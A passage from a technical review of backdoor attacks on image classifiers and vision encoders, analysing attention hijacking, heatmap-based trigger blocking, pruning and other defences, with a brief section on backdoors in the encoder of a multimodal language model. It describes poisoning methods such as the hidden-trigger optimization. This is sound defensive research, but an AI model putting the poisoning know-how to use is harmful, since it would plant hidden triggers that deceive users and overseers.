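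Lyu and colleagues counted what they call attention hijacking heads, rather than measuring the trigger's share of attention. A head qualifies if, in more than five test images, more than 30% of the tokens have their largest attention weight on the trigger's patch. Each model had 96 heads, 8 in each of 12 layers.

| Models | With at least one hijacking head | Average number of hijacking heads |
|---|---|---|
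| MNIST, backdoored | 96.3% | 21.8 |
| MNIST, clean | 64.3% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, backdoored | 99.3% | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 17.7% | 0.2 |

On MNIST, nearly two thirds of the clean models also had at least one such head, so finding one is weak evidence that a model has a backdoor. Backdoored and clean models differ much more clearly in how many of these heads they have. Lyu and colleagues still found a gap between backdoored and clean models when they varied both thresholds. In text models, 75% to 92% of the backdoored models had at least one hijacking head, compared with 3% to 10% of the clean ones.

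These counts show that many heads in a backdoored model single out the trigger, but they do not measure how much attention it received. The largest of many weights can still be only a few per cent. The definition also covers all tokens, so a head can qualify even if its class token attends to something else.

The MNIST models had almost three times as many hijacking heads as the CIFAR-10 models, which fits the high share that Weng and colleagues found on the same digits. Lyu and colleagues trained the MNIST models from scratch but started the CIFAR-10 models from ones pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Either the simpler images or the lack of pretraining could explain the difference.

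Lyu and colleagues checked whether the models reacted to any odd pattern by measuring the average distance between each token and the places it attended to. In backdoored models, this distance rose sharply when the real trigger appeared, especially in deeper layers, but stayed close to normal when they inserted a random pattern instead. This suggests that the poisoned training, and not just the patch's appearance, contributed to the shift.

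Switching off all the hijacking heads cut attack success by 55 percentage points on MNIST and 68 on CIFAR-10, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 4 and 5 points. The small loss on clean images makes it unlikely that this simply damaged the network. Switching off the same number of other heads would have been a stronger check, but the paper doesn't include that comparison.

### When in the network the shift happens

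Most of the hijacking heads were in the deeper layers. *When Attention Betrays* (2026), a study of backdoors in robot control, found a similar pattern. Clean and triggered images produced very similar attention in the shallow layers of a vision transformer, and the trigger drew attention away mainly in the deeper layers.

Karayalçin and colleagues studied the question using a model's internal vectors instead of attention maps. For each layer, they computed the average difference between the vectors for triggered images and for the same images without the trigger. They then added this difference to the vectors of clean images and checked whether the model switched to the target class. If it did, the difference contained what the later layers needed to activate the backdoor.

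Changing only the class token generally had no effect in the early layers. The success rate then rose sharply over two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack. For SSBA, which adds a faint pattern that varies with the image, the rise began around the fifth or sixth of 12 layers. In a DeiT-S with a BadNets backdoor, changing the class token worked only in the last few layers.

Changing all the tokens at once gave a different result. For fixed triggers, such as a BadNets patch or a blended overlay, it activated the backdoor from the earliest layers on. The image patch tokens therefore carry the trigger's information from the start, and the class token picks it up later. For triggers that vary from image to image, including WaNet's warp, results were weaker in the early layers because one average difference cannot match a varying pattern.

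If attention shifts to the trigger only in late layers, the shift looks smaller in a map averaged over all layers. Suppose a trigger patch receives 60% of the attention in the last four of 12 layers and an even share, about 0.5%, in the other eight. Its average is about 20%, and if the shift occurred only in the last layer, the average would be about 5%. Averaging reduces the figure much less for a trigger designed to attract attention in every layer. Part of the difference between the white square and the optimized trigger in Yuan and colleagues' maps could therefore come from how they built the maps.

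### Do whole-image triggers also take over attention?

Yuan and colleagues' overlay barely changed the attention map, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, argue that blended triggers take over attention just as patch triggers do. They build on *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025), which describes an "attention collapse" in multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. In this collapse, attention on poisoned images shifts towards the trigger's location layer by layer until the trigger dominates.

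Huang and colleagues accept that a blended trigger doesn't pull attention to one spot, but they claim that the image's ordinary content receives almost no attention while either type of trigger is active. They support this with example attention maps and an experiment in which they gradually cover the image.

The experiment divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares, masks the squares one at a time in random order, and records the encoder's output after each step. With a clean image, the output changes gradually as more of the image is masked. With a triggered image, the output hardly changes at first because the trigger determines most of it. Once the masks cover roughly half of the trigger, the backdoor stops working and the output changes abruptly. In the example maps, attention returns to the ordinary content at that point.

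The jump is good evidence that the trigger dominated the output, but it does not show that attention was the reason. Huang and colleagues also tested the method on convolutional networks. In a ResNet-18, which has no attention weights, it flagged 96% of the triggered images and 17% of the clean ones. A network can therefore ignore an image's ordinary content without any change in attention. The direct evidence for the attention claim is the set of example maps, and Huang and colleagues do not state which model produced the maps or what type of map they are.

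The conflict with Yuan and colleagues could come from the encoder, the trigger or the map. The encoders differ. BadVision, the only blended attack that Huang and colleagues tested, targets the large vision transformer inside LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal language model, and attacks this encoder directly before it is connected to the language model. Yuan and colleagues gave a much smaller classifier one more pass through the training data. An encoder trained specifically to respond to an overlay might well attend to it differently.

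The overlays also differ in that BadVision's pattern is computed for the attack, whereas the Hello Kitty picture was an ordinary image. This distinction made a large difference to attention with patch triggers, so it could matter here. But the computed patches were designed to attract attention, and a pattern computed for another purpose might not have the same effect.

An overlay trigger covers every image patch, so each patch contains both trigger and ordinary content. An attention weight applies to the whole patch and cannot show which of the two the model is using. Yuan and colleagues' normal-looking maps therefore do not refute the claim that the model ignores the ordinary content, and attention weights alone cannot confirm it.

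Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, give a theoretical reason why an overlay's map can look normal. They use entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread:

H = −Σᵢ aᵢ ln aᵢ

If attention is spread evenly over n patches, its entropy H is ln n. In LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image patches, entropy is about 1.4 when attention is spread evenly over a four-patch trigger and about 6.4 when it is spread evenly over the whole image. A model can keep its attention spread out when it has to detect a pattern that covers the whole image, so entropy need not fall. This argument is idealized because it assumes that the model distributes its attention only to extract the trigger.

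Averaging over heads could also hide an overlay's effect. *DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, found that patch triggers capture nearly all heads, while blended triggers capture only some.

The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to. Yuan and colleagues looked at where attention fell, and an overlay has no particular region for attention to concentrate on. Huang and colleagues make a claim about which content the model uses, and their masking experiment supports it better than their maps do. It is still unclear whether the encoder or the type of overlay also matters. Testing an ordinary and an optimized overlay on the same encoder, with the same map, would help answer that.

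## The experiment on locating hidden triggers from attention maps

To block a trigger, a defender has to know where it is. Subramanya and colleagues tested whether a network's own heatmap can locate it, using the attack from the lighter example. They used the heatmap to choose one small region of each triggered image, blacked it out and checked whether the attack still worked. In three networks with attention layers, the region often overlapped the trigger and the attack usually stopped, but in three convolutional networks the region mostly missed the trigger.

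### How the attack and the search worked

The experiment used all 1,000 ImageNet classes and ten pairs of source and target classes, such as lighter and bee, or unicycle and partridge. For each pair, Subramanya and colleagues added 600 poisoned images to the training data and trained the final layer for ten epochs, leaving the encoder unchanged.

The hidden-trigger attack suits this set-up. Let f(x) be the features the network computes from an image x, t a photograph of a bee, and s̃ a photograph of a lighter with the trigger pasted on. The attacker looks for a poisoned image z that solves

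minimize ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖², with every pixel of z within ε of t

The classification head receives only features, so training it on z with the label "bee" is almost the same as training it on a triggered lighter with the label "bee".

Subramanya and colleagues tested each backdoor by pasting the 30 by 30 trigger onto the validation images of the source class. ImageNet has 50 of these per class, so a success rate averaged over ten pairs is based on 500 images. For each triggered image, they computed a heatmap for the class the network predicted, using gradient-weighted rollout for the networks with attention and Grad-CAM for the convolutional ones. They smoothed the heatmap by summing its values within a small window, covered the highest-scoring region with a black square the size of the trigger, and classified the image again. They note that the second classification doubles the running time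 and that the defender needs a rough idea of the trigger's size.

CaiT is a deeper vision transformer whose final attention layers update only the class token. PatchConv is a convolutional network that replaces the usual final averaging with an attention layer. The table gives the IoU between the black square and the trigger. It also gives the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean images, both in per cent, before and after blocking.

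| Network | IoU | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 0.66 | 81.6 → 31.0 | 81.7 → 74.2 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4 → 16.4 | 79.0 → 76.9 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4 → 14.4 | 80.3 → 76.0 |
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 55.0 → 49.0 | 71.6 → 59.0 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 41.8 → 42.6 | 66.7 → 55.4 |
| ResNet50 | 0.039 | 34.8 → 37.2 | 73.9 → 63.5 |

Blocking lowered attack success on ViT-Base for all ten pairs, by between 20 and 78 percentage points. On the lighter and bee pair, one of the harder ones, 28% of attacks still succeeded after blocking. For ResNet50, blocking lowered attack success on two pairs, raised it on seven and left one unchanged. The overall rise of 2.4 points is 12 images out of 500, so it could be chance.

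The rise was much larger for one pair, with mountain bikes as the source and iPods as the target, where ResNet50's attack success rose from 42% to 62%. Blocking also cut accuracy on clean photographs of mountain bikes from 74% to 38%, so the black square probably often covered part of the bike. Hiding the bike while leaving the trigger in place removes evidence for the correct answer and makes the attack easier.

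When blocking stopped the attack, it usually also restored the correct label. With the trigger present, ViT-Base classified 21.4% of the source images correctly, and blocking raised this to 66.0%. This is close to the 73.2% it reached on clean source images with a region blacked out, which is a reasonable ceiling for this method. Blocking raised accuracy from 5.8% to 56.8% in CaiT and from 44.8% to 67.0% in PatchConv.

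### What an IoU of 0.47 means

An IoU of 0.47 sounds like a near miss, but IoU is a strict measure for two squares of equal size. If they share a fraction x of their area, their combined area is 2 − x, so

IoU = x / (2 − x), and therefore x = 2 · IoU / (1 + IoU)

The squares for ViT-Base had an average IoU of 0.47, which means they covered between 47% and 64% of the trigger on average. If every image had an IoU of 0.47, each square would cover about 64% of its trigger. If 47% of the squares matched the trigger exactly and the rest missed it completely, the average coverage would be 47%. These are the two extremes because IoU rises faster and faster as the share of the trigger covered grows.

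Failed attacks complicate the average further. When the trigger doesn't work, the model usually predicts "lighter", and the heatmap for that prediction is unlikely to highlight the trigger. Subramanya and colleagues do not state whether their IoU includes these images. If it does, and if they contributed nothing, dividing the IoU by the attack success rate gives the average for successful attacks. The last column shows this value, which is an upper limit.

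| Network | Reported IoU | Average share of trigger covered | Highest possible IoU on successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT | 0.66 | 66–80% | 0.81 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 47–64% | 0.77 |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 27–43% | 0.70 |
| VGG16 | 0.19 | 19–32% | 0.35 |
| ResNet18 | 0.07 | 7–13% | 0.17 |
| ResNet50 | 0.039 | 4–8% | 0.11 |

Failed attacks could explain most of the difference between the three networks with attention, and why PatchConv's IoU is only slightly higher than VGG16's even though blocking worked far better on PatchConv. They cannot explain ResNet50's result, because 0.11 is still very low. But a randomly placed square would have an average IoU of only about 0.015 with a randomly placed trigger, so even ResNet50's heatmap contained some information about the trigger's position.

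The blocking results fit the idea that ViT-Base's average IoU is mostly a mixture of good hits and misses. Suppose every square either covered the trigger exactly and stopped the attack or missed the trigger completely, and that failed attacks contributed nothing to the average. Then 77% of the successful attacks would have been hits, and blocking would have left a success rate of about 14%, close to the reported figure.

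The same calculation doesn't work for CaiT: it predicts a remaining success rate of about 16%, but the actual rate was 31.0%. CaiT may respond to a trigger that is only partly visible, in which case a good overlap would not be enough to stop the attack. The figures from before and after blocking may also come from different models. Before blocking, CaiT's attack success was 83.9% and its clean accuracy 85.3% in the 2022 preprint, compared with 81.6% and 81.7% in the final version, yet the IoU and all the figures after blocking are identical in both.

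### Clean images, block size and training with blocking

A defender cannot tell in advance which images are triggered, so the method blacks out part of every image. Clean accuracy fell by about 2 points for ViT-Base, 4 for PatchConv, 7.5 for CaiT and between 10 and 13 for the convolutional networks. Subramanya and colleagues attribute the loss to covering regions the network needs. Grad-CAM may put the square on the middle of the object more often than rollout does, which would explain the larger drop in the convolutional networks, or those networks may be less robust to black squares. Blacking out random squares of the same size on clean images would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not report that test for all six networks.

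The experiment also varied the side of the square from 10 to 70 pixels on ViT-Base. Attack success was lowest at 30, the size of the trigger, but stayed below the undefended rate at every other size, and accuracy on clean source images changed little. A 10 by 10 square can cover at most 11% of the trigger, so damaging a small part of it is sometimes enough. The reason larger squares did worse is less clear, since a 70 by 70 square centred on the trigger would cover it completely. A larger window may also take in other bright areas and shift away from the trigger. Another possible reason is that a large square hides more of the object, as in the mountain bike example.

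Blocking during training improved the results for ViT-Base. In one version, Subramanya and colleagues computed the heatmap for each training image's label and replaced the most important 30 by 30 region with a black square. In another, called token drop, they removed the corresponding tokens, so the network's input had no artificial black area.

| Training method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean source images |
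|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.4 → 16.4 | 77.4 → 73.2 |
| Black squares | 59.0 → 12.6 | 79.8 → 76.4 |
| Token drop | 42.0 → 8.0 | 88.3 → 82.7 |

In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images never contain the trigger, so this procedure could not have worked by removing triggers from the training data. Subramanya and colleagues suggest that the procedure teaches the model to use larger parts of the image and rely less on any small region.

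The gain from black squares is modest, 3.8 points or 19 images out of 500 after blocking at test time. Token drop has a much larger apparent gain, but its results probably come from a different set of class pairs. An average over ten pairs of 50 images each must be a multiple of 0.2%, but the exact accuracy figure for token drop is 88.33%, which would fit an average over six pairs. Clean source accuracy under standard training ranges from 42% to 92% across pairs, so part of the apparent gain could come from the choice of pairs.

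### The poisoning could not have changed the attention

Subramanya and colleagues conclude that highlighting the trigger is an inherent property of transformer architectures, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the encoder was frozen. The poisoning could therefore affect the heatmap only through the gradient, which depends on the classification head's weights.

The way the head learns explains why the trigger lights up. In standard training, an image with features f and the label "bee" changes the weights for "bee" by

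η (1 − p) f

where p is the probability the model currently gives to "bee" and η is the learning rate. An ordinary lighter with features f(s) changes the same weights by −η p f(s). The poisoned images therefore add multiples of f(s̃), the features of a lighter with the trigger, and ordinary lighters subtract multiples of f(s). The features that all lighters share tend to cancel, and what remains points roughly along f(s̃) − f(s), which is the change the trigger makes to the class token's final vector.

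A gradient-weighted map for "bee" highlights patches that push the class token toward "bee", which probably hold the trigger. Because the method multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, the map can highlight a trigger that receives only a moderate share of attention, but not one that receives none. The experiment shows that a clean encoder passes on enough information about an arbitrary square to locate it from the gradient, but not that attention concentrates on the square.

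In another test that fits this account, Subramanya and colleagues pasted patches onto a random half of the ImageNet images and trained a linear classifier to tell which images had one. The classifier was most accurate when it used the vision transformer's features. They regard the test as inconclusive because accuracy did not consistently match attack success across architectures, but it suggests that an ordinary pasted square is easy to detect from a transformer's features.

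The paper doesn't report an IoU for two heatmaps that would show how much of the result comes from attention. Plain rollout on the same triggered images would show whether the clean encoder already attends heavily to the square. A gradient-weighted map for "bee" from the unpoisoned model would show how much the poisoned head adds. Both need only the models from the original experiment.

### Is the convolutional network or Grad-CAM to blame?

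Comparing ViT-Base with ResNet50 changes both the network and the heatmap method. To check whether Grad-CAM explained the difference in results, Subramanya and colleagues tried two other methods on ResNet18. Score-CAM weights each feature channel by its effect on the class score when the channel is used as a mask, and FullGrad combines gradients from the input and every layer. Blocking did not lower attack success with any of the methods. The rate was 41.8% without blocking, 42.6% with Grad-CAM, 42.2% with Score-CAM and 43.2% with FullGrad. They conclude that the difference comes from the architecture.

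The resolution of the heatmap does not explain the failure either. Even on ResNet50's coarse grid, a method that always centred the square on the cell containing the trigger's centre would reach an average IoU of about 0.39, ten times the actual result.

In a ResNet, Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer is also more exact than it might seem. The network averages each channel over all N positions and applies one linear layer, so the score for class c is

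y_c = b_c + (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ w_cₖ Fₖᵢ

Before Grad-CAM removes negative values, its value at position i equals that position's contribution to the score, up to a constant factor. So if the hottest cell is not on the trigger, some other cell contributed more to the score for "bee". For example, earlier layers may have spread the trigger's influence to neighbouring cells, or the object may have contributed most of the score while the trigger added just enough to change the prediction. In one of the preprint's examples, ResNet50's heatmap partly covered the trigger but peaked on the main object, so the square missed the trigger. A method that blacks out only one region will miss a trigger in the second-hottest region.

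The failure therefore depends on the architecture, but a convolutional network's behaviour may still give a clue to where the trigger is. Covering different parts of the image and watching the output would avoid the last-layer problem, because it measures the effect of each region directly. The choice of method made a large difference in work on self-supervised learning, in which an encoder learns from images without labels. PatchSearch, a defence described in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), groups the training images into clusters and applies Grad-CAM to the cluster assignments to find candidate triggers. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) replaces Grad-CAM with random masks and looks for those that move an image to another cluster.

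On a poisoned set of images from 100 ImageNet classes, only 3 of the 100 patches that PatchSearch ranked highest using Grad-CAM were real triggers, compared with 96 using masking. These figures measure how well each method finds triggers in a dataset where only 0.5% of the images are poisoned, so they are not comparable with an IoU, but they show that Grad-CAM can fail on data where masking succeeds. Subramanya and colleagues tried three heatmap methods on ResNet18 but did not try masking on their convolutional networks, so their results do not rule out that masking would work there.

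### Repeating the test with trained encoders

When the encoder is also trained on an attacker's data, its attention weights can change, and blocking might work better or worse. Two later studies applied the same defence to fine-tuned vision transformers. In *Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay*, Li (2024) fine-tuned ViT-Small on data poisoned with a white square and a grid pattern in the lower right corner, then placed a 30 by 30 black square at the maximum of the gradient-weighted map. In *PASTA*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-Base and tested the defence on several attacks, including a BadNets trigger the size of one image patch, the hidden-trigger attack and BadViT.

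The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after blocking. The ViT-Small results are Li's. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with fewer classes.

| Model and trigger | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small, white square | 97.5 → 34.7 | 98.5 → 54.4 | – |
| ViT-Small, grid pattern | 100 → 12.6 | 100 → 7.6 | – |
| ViT-Base, BadNets patch | 99.7 → 33.6 | – | 99.9 → 3.0 |
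| ViT-Base, hidden trigger | 69.6 → 56.0 | – | 81.3 → 72.2 |
| ViT-Base, BadViT | 100 → 99.3 | – | 99.9 → 98.4 |

Blocking works against ordinary visible patches even when the encoder has been trained on them. Li found similar reductions in attack success on German traffic signs, to 29.1% for the white square and 22.0% for the grid, and the defence lowered clean accuracy by at most about 2 points on any of the three datasets. But the size of the effect varies a lot. On Tiny ImageNet, the white-square attack still succeeded more than half the time, while the grid in the same corner almost stopped working. A plain white area may stand out less in the attention map than a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs.

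The hidden-trigger result did not replicate. When Liu and colleagues tested blocking on ImageNet, it reduced attack success by only 9 points, compared with 45 in the original experiment, and reduced clean accuracy by 11 points instead of 2. These results resemble those for ResNet50 in the original experiment and suggest that the square often landed on the object instead of the trigger, though Liu and colleagues do not report an IoU that would confirm this.

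Fine-tuning may explain the difference, but the attacks also differed. Liu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the ImageNet training images, 20 times the proportion in the original experiment. Their backdoored model was 68.9% accurate on clean images, compared with 77.3% for the unpoisoned model, whereas poisoning barely changed accuracy in the original experiment. Fine-tuning with the original 600 images and the same ten pairs would show whether the result required the frozen encoder.

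The most surprising result is for BadViT, whose trigger is designed to draw as much attention as possible. Blocking had almost no effect on the attack on ImageNet, though it lowered the success rate from 100% to 52% on a ten-class subset. Heavy attention on a trigger evidently does not guarantee that this defence will remove it.

Both studies started from pretrained encoders, which may keep much of their original attention behaviour. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) argues that when an attacker fine-tunes a clean model, the model's knowledge of ordinary images and its knowledge of the backdoor are separate from the start. An encoder that learns both from scratch could behave differently. Subramanya and colleagues trained a ViT-Small from scratch on BadNets data, and the attack succeeded on 98.4% of images, but they did not test whether that model's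 heatmap could find the trigger.

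## How convolutional networks detect triggers

In the hidden-trigger experiment, the attack worked on about a third of ResNet50's test images, although the heatmap almost never highlighted the trigger (an IoU of 0.039). The trigger changed the prediction, so the network must have detected it. Convolutional networks detect triggers through their channels, and the way the last layers combine those channels helps explain why Grad-CAM highlights some triggers and not others.

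### From a filter to a class score

At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights, adds up the products and an offset, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has a weight of 1 in the centre, −1/8 in the other eight squares and an offset of −0.9. Before the offset, a single bright pixel on a black background gives 1, the middle of a thin line gives 0.75 and an evenly bright area gives 0. After the offset, only the single pixel gives a positive activation. This filter would detect a one-pixel trigger and ignore most handwriting.

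Gu and colleagues found filters of this kind in networks they trained on MNIST digits. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and another was a small pattern in the same place. In both networks, some of the 16 filters in the first layer appeared to detect only the trigger.

Gu and colleagues saw no filters dedicated to the trigger in their traffic-sign network. Signs and the stickers on them appear in photographs at many sizes and angles, which makes it hard for one small filter to match a sticker every time. They suggest that the network instead detects the trigger over several layers, with early layers picking out edges and patches of colour and later ones combining them. Later layers can do this because they draw on larger regions of the image. In the digit network, a value in the first layer depends on 5 by 5 pixels, and a value after the second round of pooling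 depends on 16 by 16.

The last step turns channels into class scores. A ResNet averages each channel over the whole image and passes one number per channel to the classification head. AlexNet and the VGG networks use fully connected layers instead, which have separate weights for each position.

### Averaging compared with softmax

Average pooling gives each of the 49 locations in ResNet50's 7 by 7 grid a weight of 1/49, whatever it contains, so a trigger can gain influence only through the size of its activation. In softmax attention, the weight depends on the content, so a trigger can increase its own weight.

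The table compares average pooling and attention for a trigger that occupies one of 49 locations. For average pooling, it gives the activation the trigger needs if the channel's value is 1 at every other location. For attention, it gives how far the trigger's attention score must exceed the score shared by all the other locations.

| Trigger's share of the total | Activation needed with average pooling | Score lead needed with softmax |
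|---|---|---|
| 2% (an even share) | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 48 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 432 | 6.1 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the middle one. Going from half of the total to nine tenths requires an activation nine times as large with average pooling, but an attention score only 2.2 higher.

A convolutional network can detect a trigger with a channel that is zero everywhere else in the image. The trigger then accounts for the channel's entire average, however small its activation, but it still has to outweigh the other channels in the class scores. Because the average is taken over 49 locations, one unit of activation at one location raises the target class's score, relative to the original class, by w/49, where w is the difference between the head's weights on that channel for the two classes. To cancel a 5-point lead, the products of w and activation must add up to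 245. Ten channels would reach this total if each had an activation of 10 and a w of 2.45.

When a trigger gains attention in a vision transformer, other patches lose the same amount. Average pooling in a convolutional network weights all positions equally, so the object's evidence for the original class still counts in full unless earlier layers have weakened it. Researchers can test whether this difference matters by replacing a transformer's attention with mixing layers whose weights are the same for every image.

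*Viraliency* (2017) describes two alternatives to average pooling. Global max pooling keeps only the largest value in each channel, and a compromise between max and average pooling averages the N largest. With max pooling, a trigger's activation only has to exceed the highest activation elsewhere in the channel, so a value slightly above 1 would be enough in the example above.

### Channels that respond to the trigger

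In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues compared the average activations of the last convolutional layer on clean and triggered images. Three groups of channels were active only when the trigger was present, while the others hardly changed.

They kept the convolutional layers of the backdoored US network and retrained the remaining layers on clean Swedish signs. To strengthen the backdoor, they multiplied the input weights of these three groups of channels by up to 100. The attack was meant to make the network misclassify triggered signs, so lower accuracy on them means a stronger backdoor.

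| Factor | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The gap between clean and triggered signs grew from 13 to 29 points, so the channels carry the backdoor. In a network without a backdoor, the gap was only 2.5 points. Amplification also lowered performance on clean signs by 15 points, so the channels were probably slightly active on some clean Swedish signs. However, scaling the weights without the offset could also have activated some channels.

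A defender can look for such channels without knowing the trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, ran clean inputs through backdoored networks and recorded the average activation of each channel in the last convolutional layer. They then removed channels one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by about 4 percentage points. Attack success fell from 99% to 0% in a face-recognition network whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 77% to 13% in a network for spoken digits, and from 98% to 35% in one for traffic signs. In the traffic-sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, which makes the attack harder to stop.

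The backdoor's success rate stayed high until 68% to 82% of the channels had been removed, then dropped sharply. The first channels removed were ones that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, followed by the trigger-sensitive ones. These results are good evidence that ordinary poisoning leaves much of the backdoor in channels that clean images barely activate.

However, a backdoor doesn't need separate channels. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues designed an attack that removes the quiet channels, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones and then puts the removed channels back as decoys. In the traffic-sign and speech networks, clean and triggered inputs activated the same 3% to 15% of channels. Pruning the face network pushed clean accuracy below 23% before it stopped the attack, and reducing the speech attack's success rate to 13% now lowered accuracy by 55 points instead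 of 4. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can also work by suppressing channels that clean images activate, or by changing how strongly a shared channel responds.

Their solution was to prune the network and then retrain it briefly on clean data, which lowered attack success to between 0% and 37% in all three networks, with or without decoys. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, repeated this on CIFAR-10 with newer attacks. It worked well against a BadNets patch, removing the backdoor almost completely when they pruned 90% of the channels. Retraining alone sharply reduced the success of WaNet's warp and SSBA's faint pattern, so the results provide little evidence about whether those two attacks rely on separate channels.

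It is also unclear whether the idea works for vision transformers, which have no convolutional channels to prune after the first step. In the PASTA study, Liu and colleagues pruned neurons in a transformer's fully connected layers. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, clean accuracy fell almost to zero while attack success stayed high. But they tested only their own attack, which was designed to be hard to notice, and a backdoor triggered by an ordinary patch might be easier to prune away.

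### Grad-CAM on visible triggers

If a few channels respond only to the trigger and strongly support the target class, Grad-CAM should highlight the trigger. Several studies of visible triggers found that it does.

Abad and colleagues compared heatmaps from clean and backdoored networks on CIFAR-10 photographs enlarged to 128 by 128 pixels. They poisoned 2% of the training images with a black square about 10 pixels wide in the top left corner. When the trigger was present, the heatmap moved to it in the backdoored GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 and VGG-19 but stayed in place in the clean versions. They showed example images but did not measure how much the heatmaps overlapped the trigger.

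AlexNet was the exception, with a heatmap that covered the whole image. But it also learned the backdoor poorly, so its heatmap is weak evidence of how a convolutional network handles a trigger that works. Abad and colleagues suspect that AlexNet's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, are part of the reason.

The training set-up may also have contributed. In the other three networks, Abad and colleagues froze the convolutional filters and trained only the final layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale every channel. AlexNet has no batch normalization, and training only its final layer gave a success rate near zero, so they trained all its fully connected layers. Unlike AlexNet, the other networks could amplify a trigger-sensitive channel at many depths.

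The defences *SentiNet* and *Februus* use Grad-CAM to find the trigger. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) cuts out the region that Grad-CAM highlights and pastes it onto 100 clean images. If most of them switch to the same class, the region probably holds a trigger. As a control, *SentiNet* also pastes a region of the same shape filled with random noise, because a large region can cause errors just by covering the object.

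The method flagged 365 of 368 successful attacks (99.2%) on a VGG-16 network for face recognition, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of clean images. On the traffic-sign network from BadNets, with a flower sticker as the trigger, it flagged 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and wrongly flagged 13% of clean images. Chou and colleagues think the likely cause of the worse results is the traffic-sign network's coarser heatmap, which has 12 by 12 cells compared with 16 by 16 in the face network. A coarser heatmap is more likely to include parts of the image unrelated to the trigger.

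The face network's trigger was also easier to find, because the attacker had computed it to excite particular neurons. Even so, the highlighted region could include the face as well as the trigger, so Chou and colleagues also compute heatmaps for other likely classes and subtract them. A detection rate of 99% does not mean the raw heatmap located the trigger accurately.

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) removes the trigger instead of just flagging it. The method covers every part of the image where the heatmap exceeds a threshold, then fills the gap using a generative network. Attack success fell from 100% to nearly 0% on four datasets, with triggers such as a flower sticker and a facial tattoo. Because a threshold sets the size of the removed region, the region can include much of the image around the trigger. Filling the gap makes up for this damage, and without that step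 accuracy fell by up to 10 points.

In *What Do You See?*, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) poisoned networks on ImageNet, using grey squares of different sizes as triggers. They drew a box around the region that each heatmap method highlighted and measured its overlap with the trigger as intersection over union (IoU). They then replaced the pixels in the box with those of the original photograph and counted how often the network predicted the correct label again.

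The table compares Grad-CAM with LIME, which covers different parts of the image and estimates how much each part matters from how the output changes. All the triggers were in a corner.

| Network and trigger width | Grad-CAM: IoU | Grad-CAM: label restored | LIME: IoU | LIME: label restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 20 pixels | 0.26 | 63% | 0.56 | 98% |
| VGG-16, 40 pixels | 0.17 | 13% | 0.49 | 75% |
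| VGG-16, 60 pixels | 0.22 | 24% | 0.43 | 60% |
| ResNet-50, 20 pixels | 0.16 | 100% | 0.57 | 97% |
| ResNet-50, 40 pixels | 0.59 | 100% | 0.39 | 68% |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM restored the label every time, even where the IoU was only 0.16. If the box contained the whole trigger, it must have been about 50 pixels wide for the 20-pixel trigger and about 52 for the 40-pixel one. The highlighted region was thus about the same size for both triggers, as expected with grid cells 32 pixels apart. A low IoU can therefore mean that the map is coarse rather than that it highlights the wrong place.

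Grad-CAM often missed a plainly visible trigger on VGG-16. LIME found much more of the trigger in the same networks, so they did contain the information needed to locate it. Grad-CAM gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, which is exact for a ResNet but only an approximation for VGG-16, where every position has its own weights. That could explain the difference, but it does not explain why Grad-CAM worked for Chou and colleagues on a VGG-16. Their computed trigger and more uniform face photographs may have made the task easier.

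### Why hidden triggers are harder to locate

Subramanya and colleagues also used ResNet50, ImageNet and Grad-CAM, but found that blocking failed completely. Lin and colleagues got a perfect score with the same architecture, so the architecture alone can't explain the failure. The hidden-trigger experiment differs from the studies of visible triggers in at least four ways.

The first is the trigger's strength. A BadNets backdoor often works on nearly every image, so its trigger has to affect the prediction more than almost any object does. In ResNet50, the hidden trigger failed on most images, even though it had to work on only one source class at a time. A trigger this weak may only barely change the prediction, in which case the hottest part of the map can easily be somewhere else.

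Which layers the attacker trains probably also matters. With a frozen encoder, as in the hidden-trigger experiment, the classification head can only combine existing channels. An arbitrary coloured square activates some of them, but so do many ordinary objects. If the attacker trains the convolutional layers, the network can develop channels that respond only to the trigger, and these make its location stand out. Abad and colleagues' networks fall in between, since their filters were frozen but each channel's scale could be trained.

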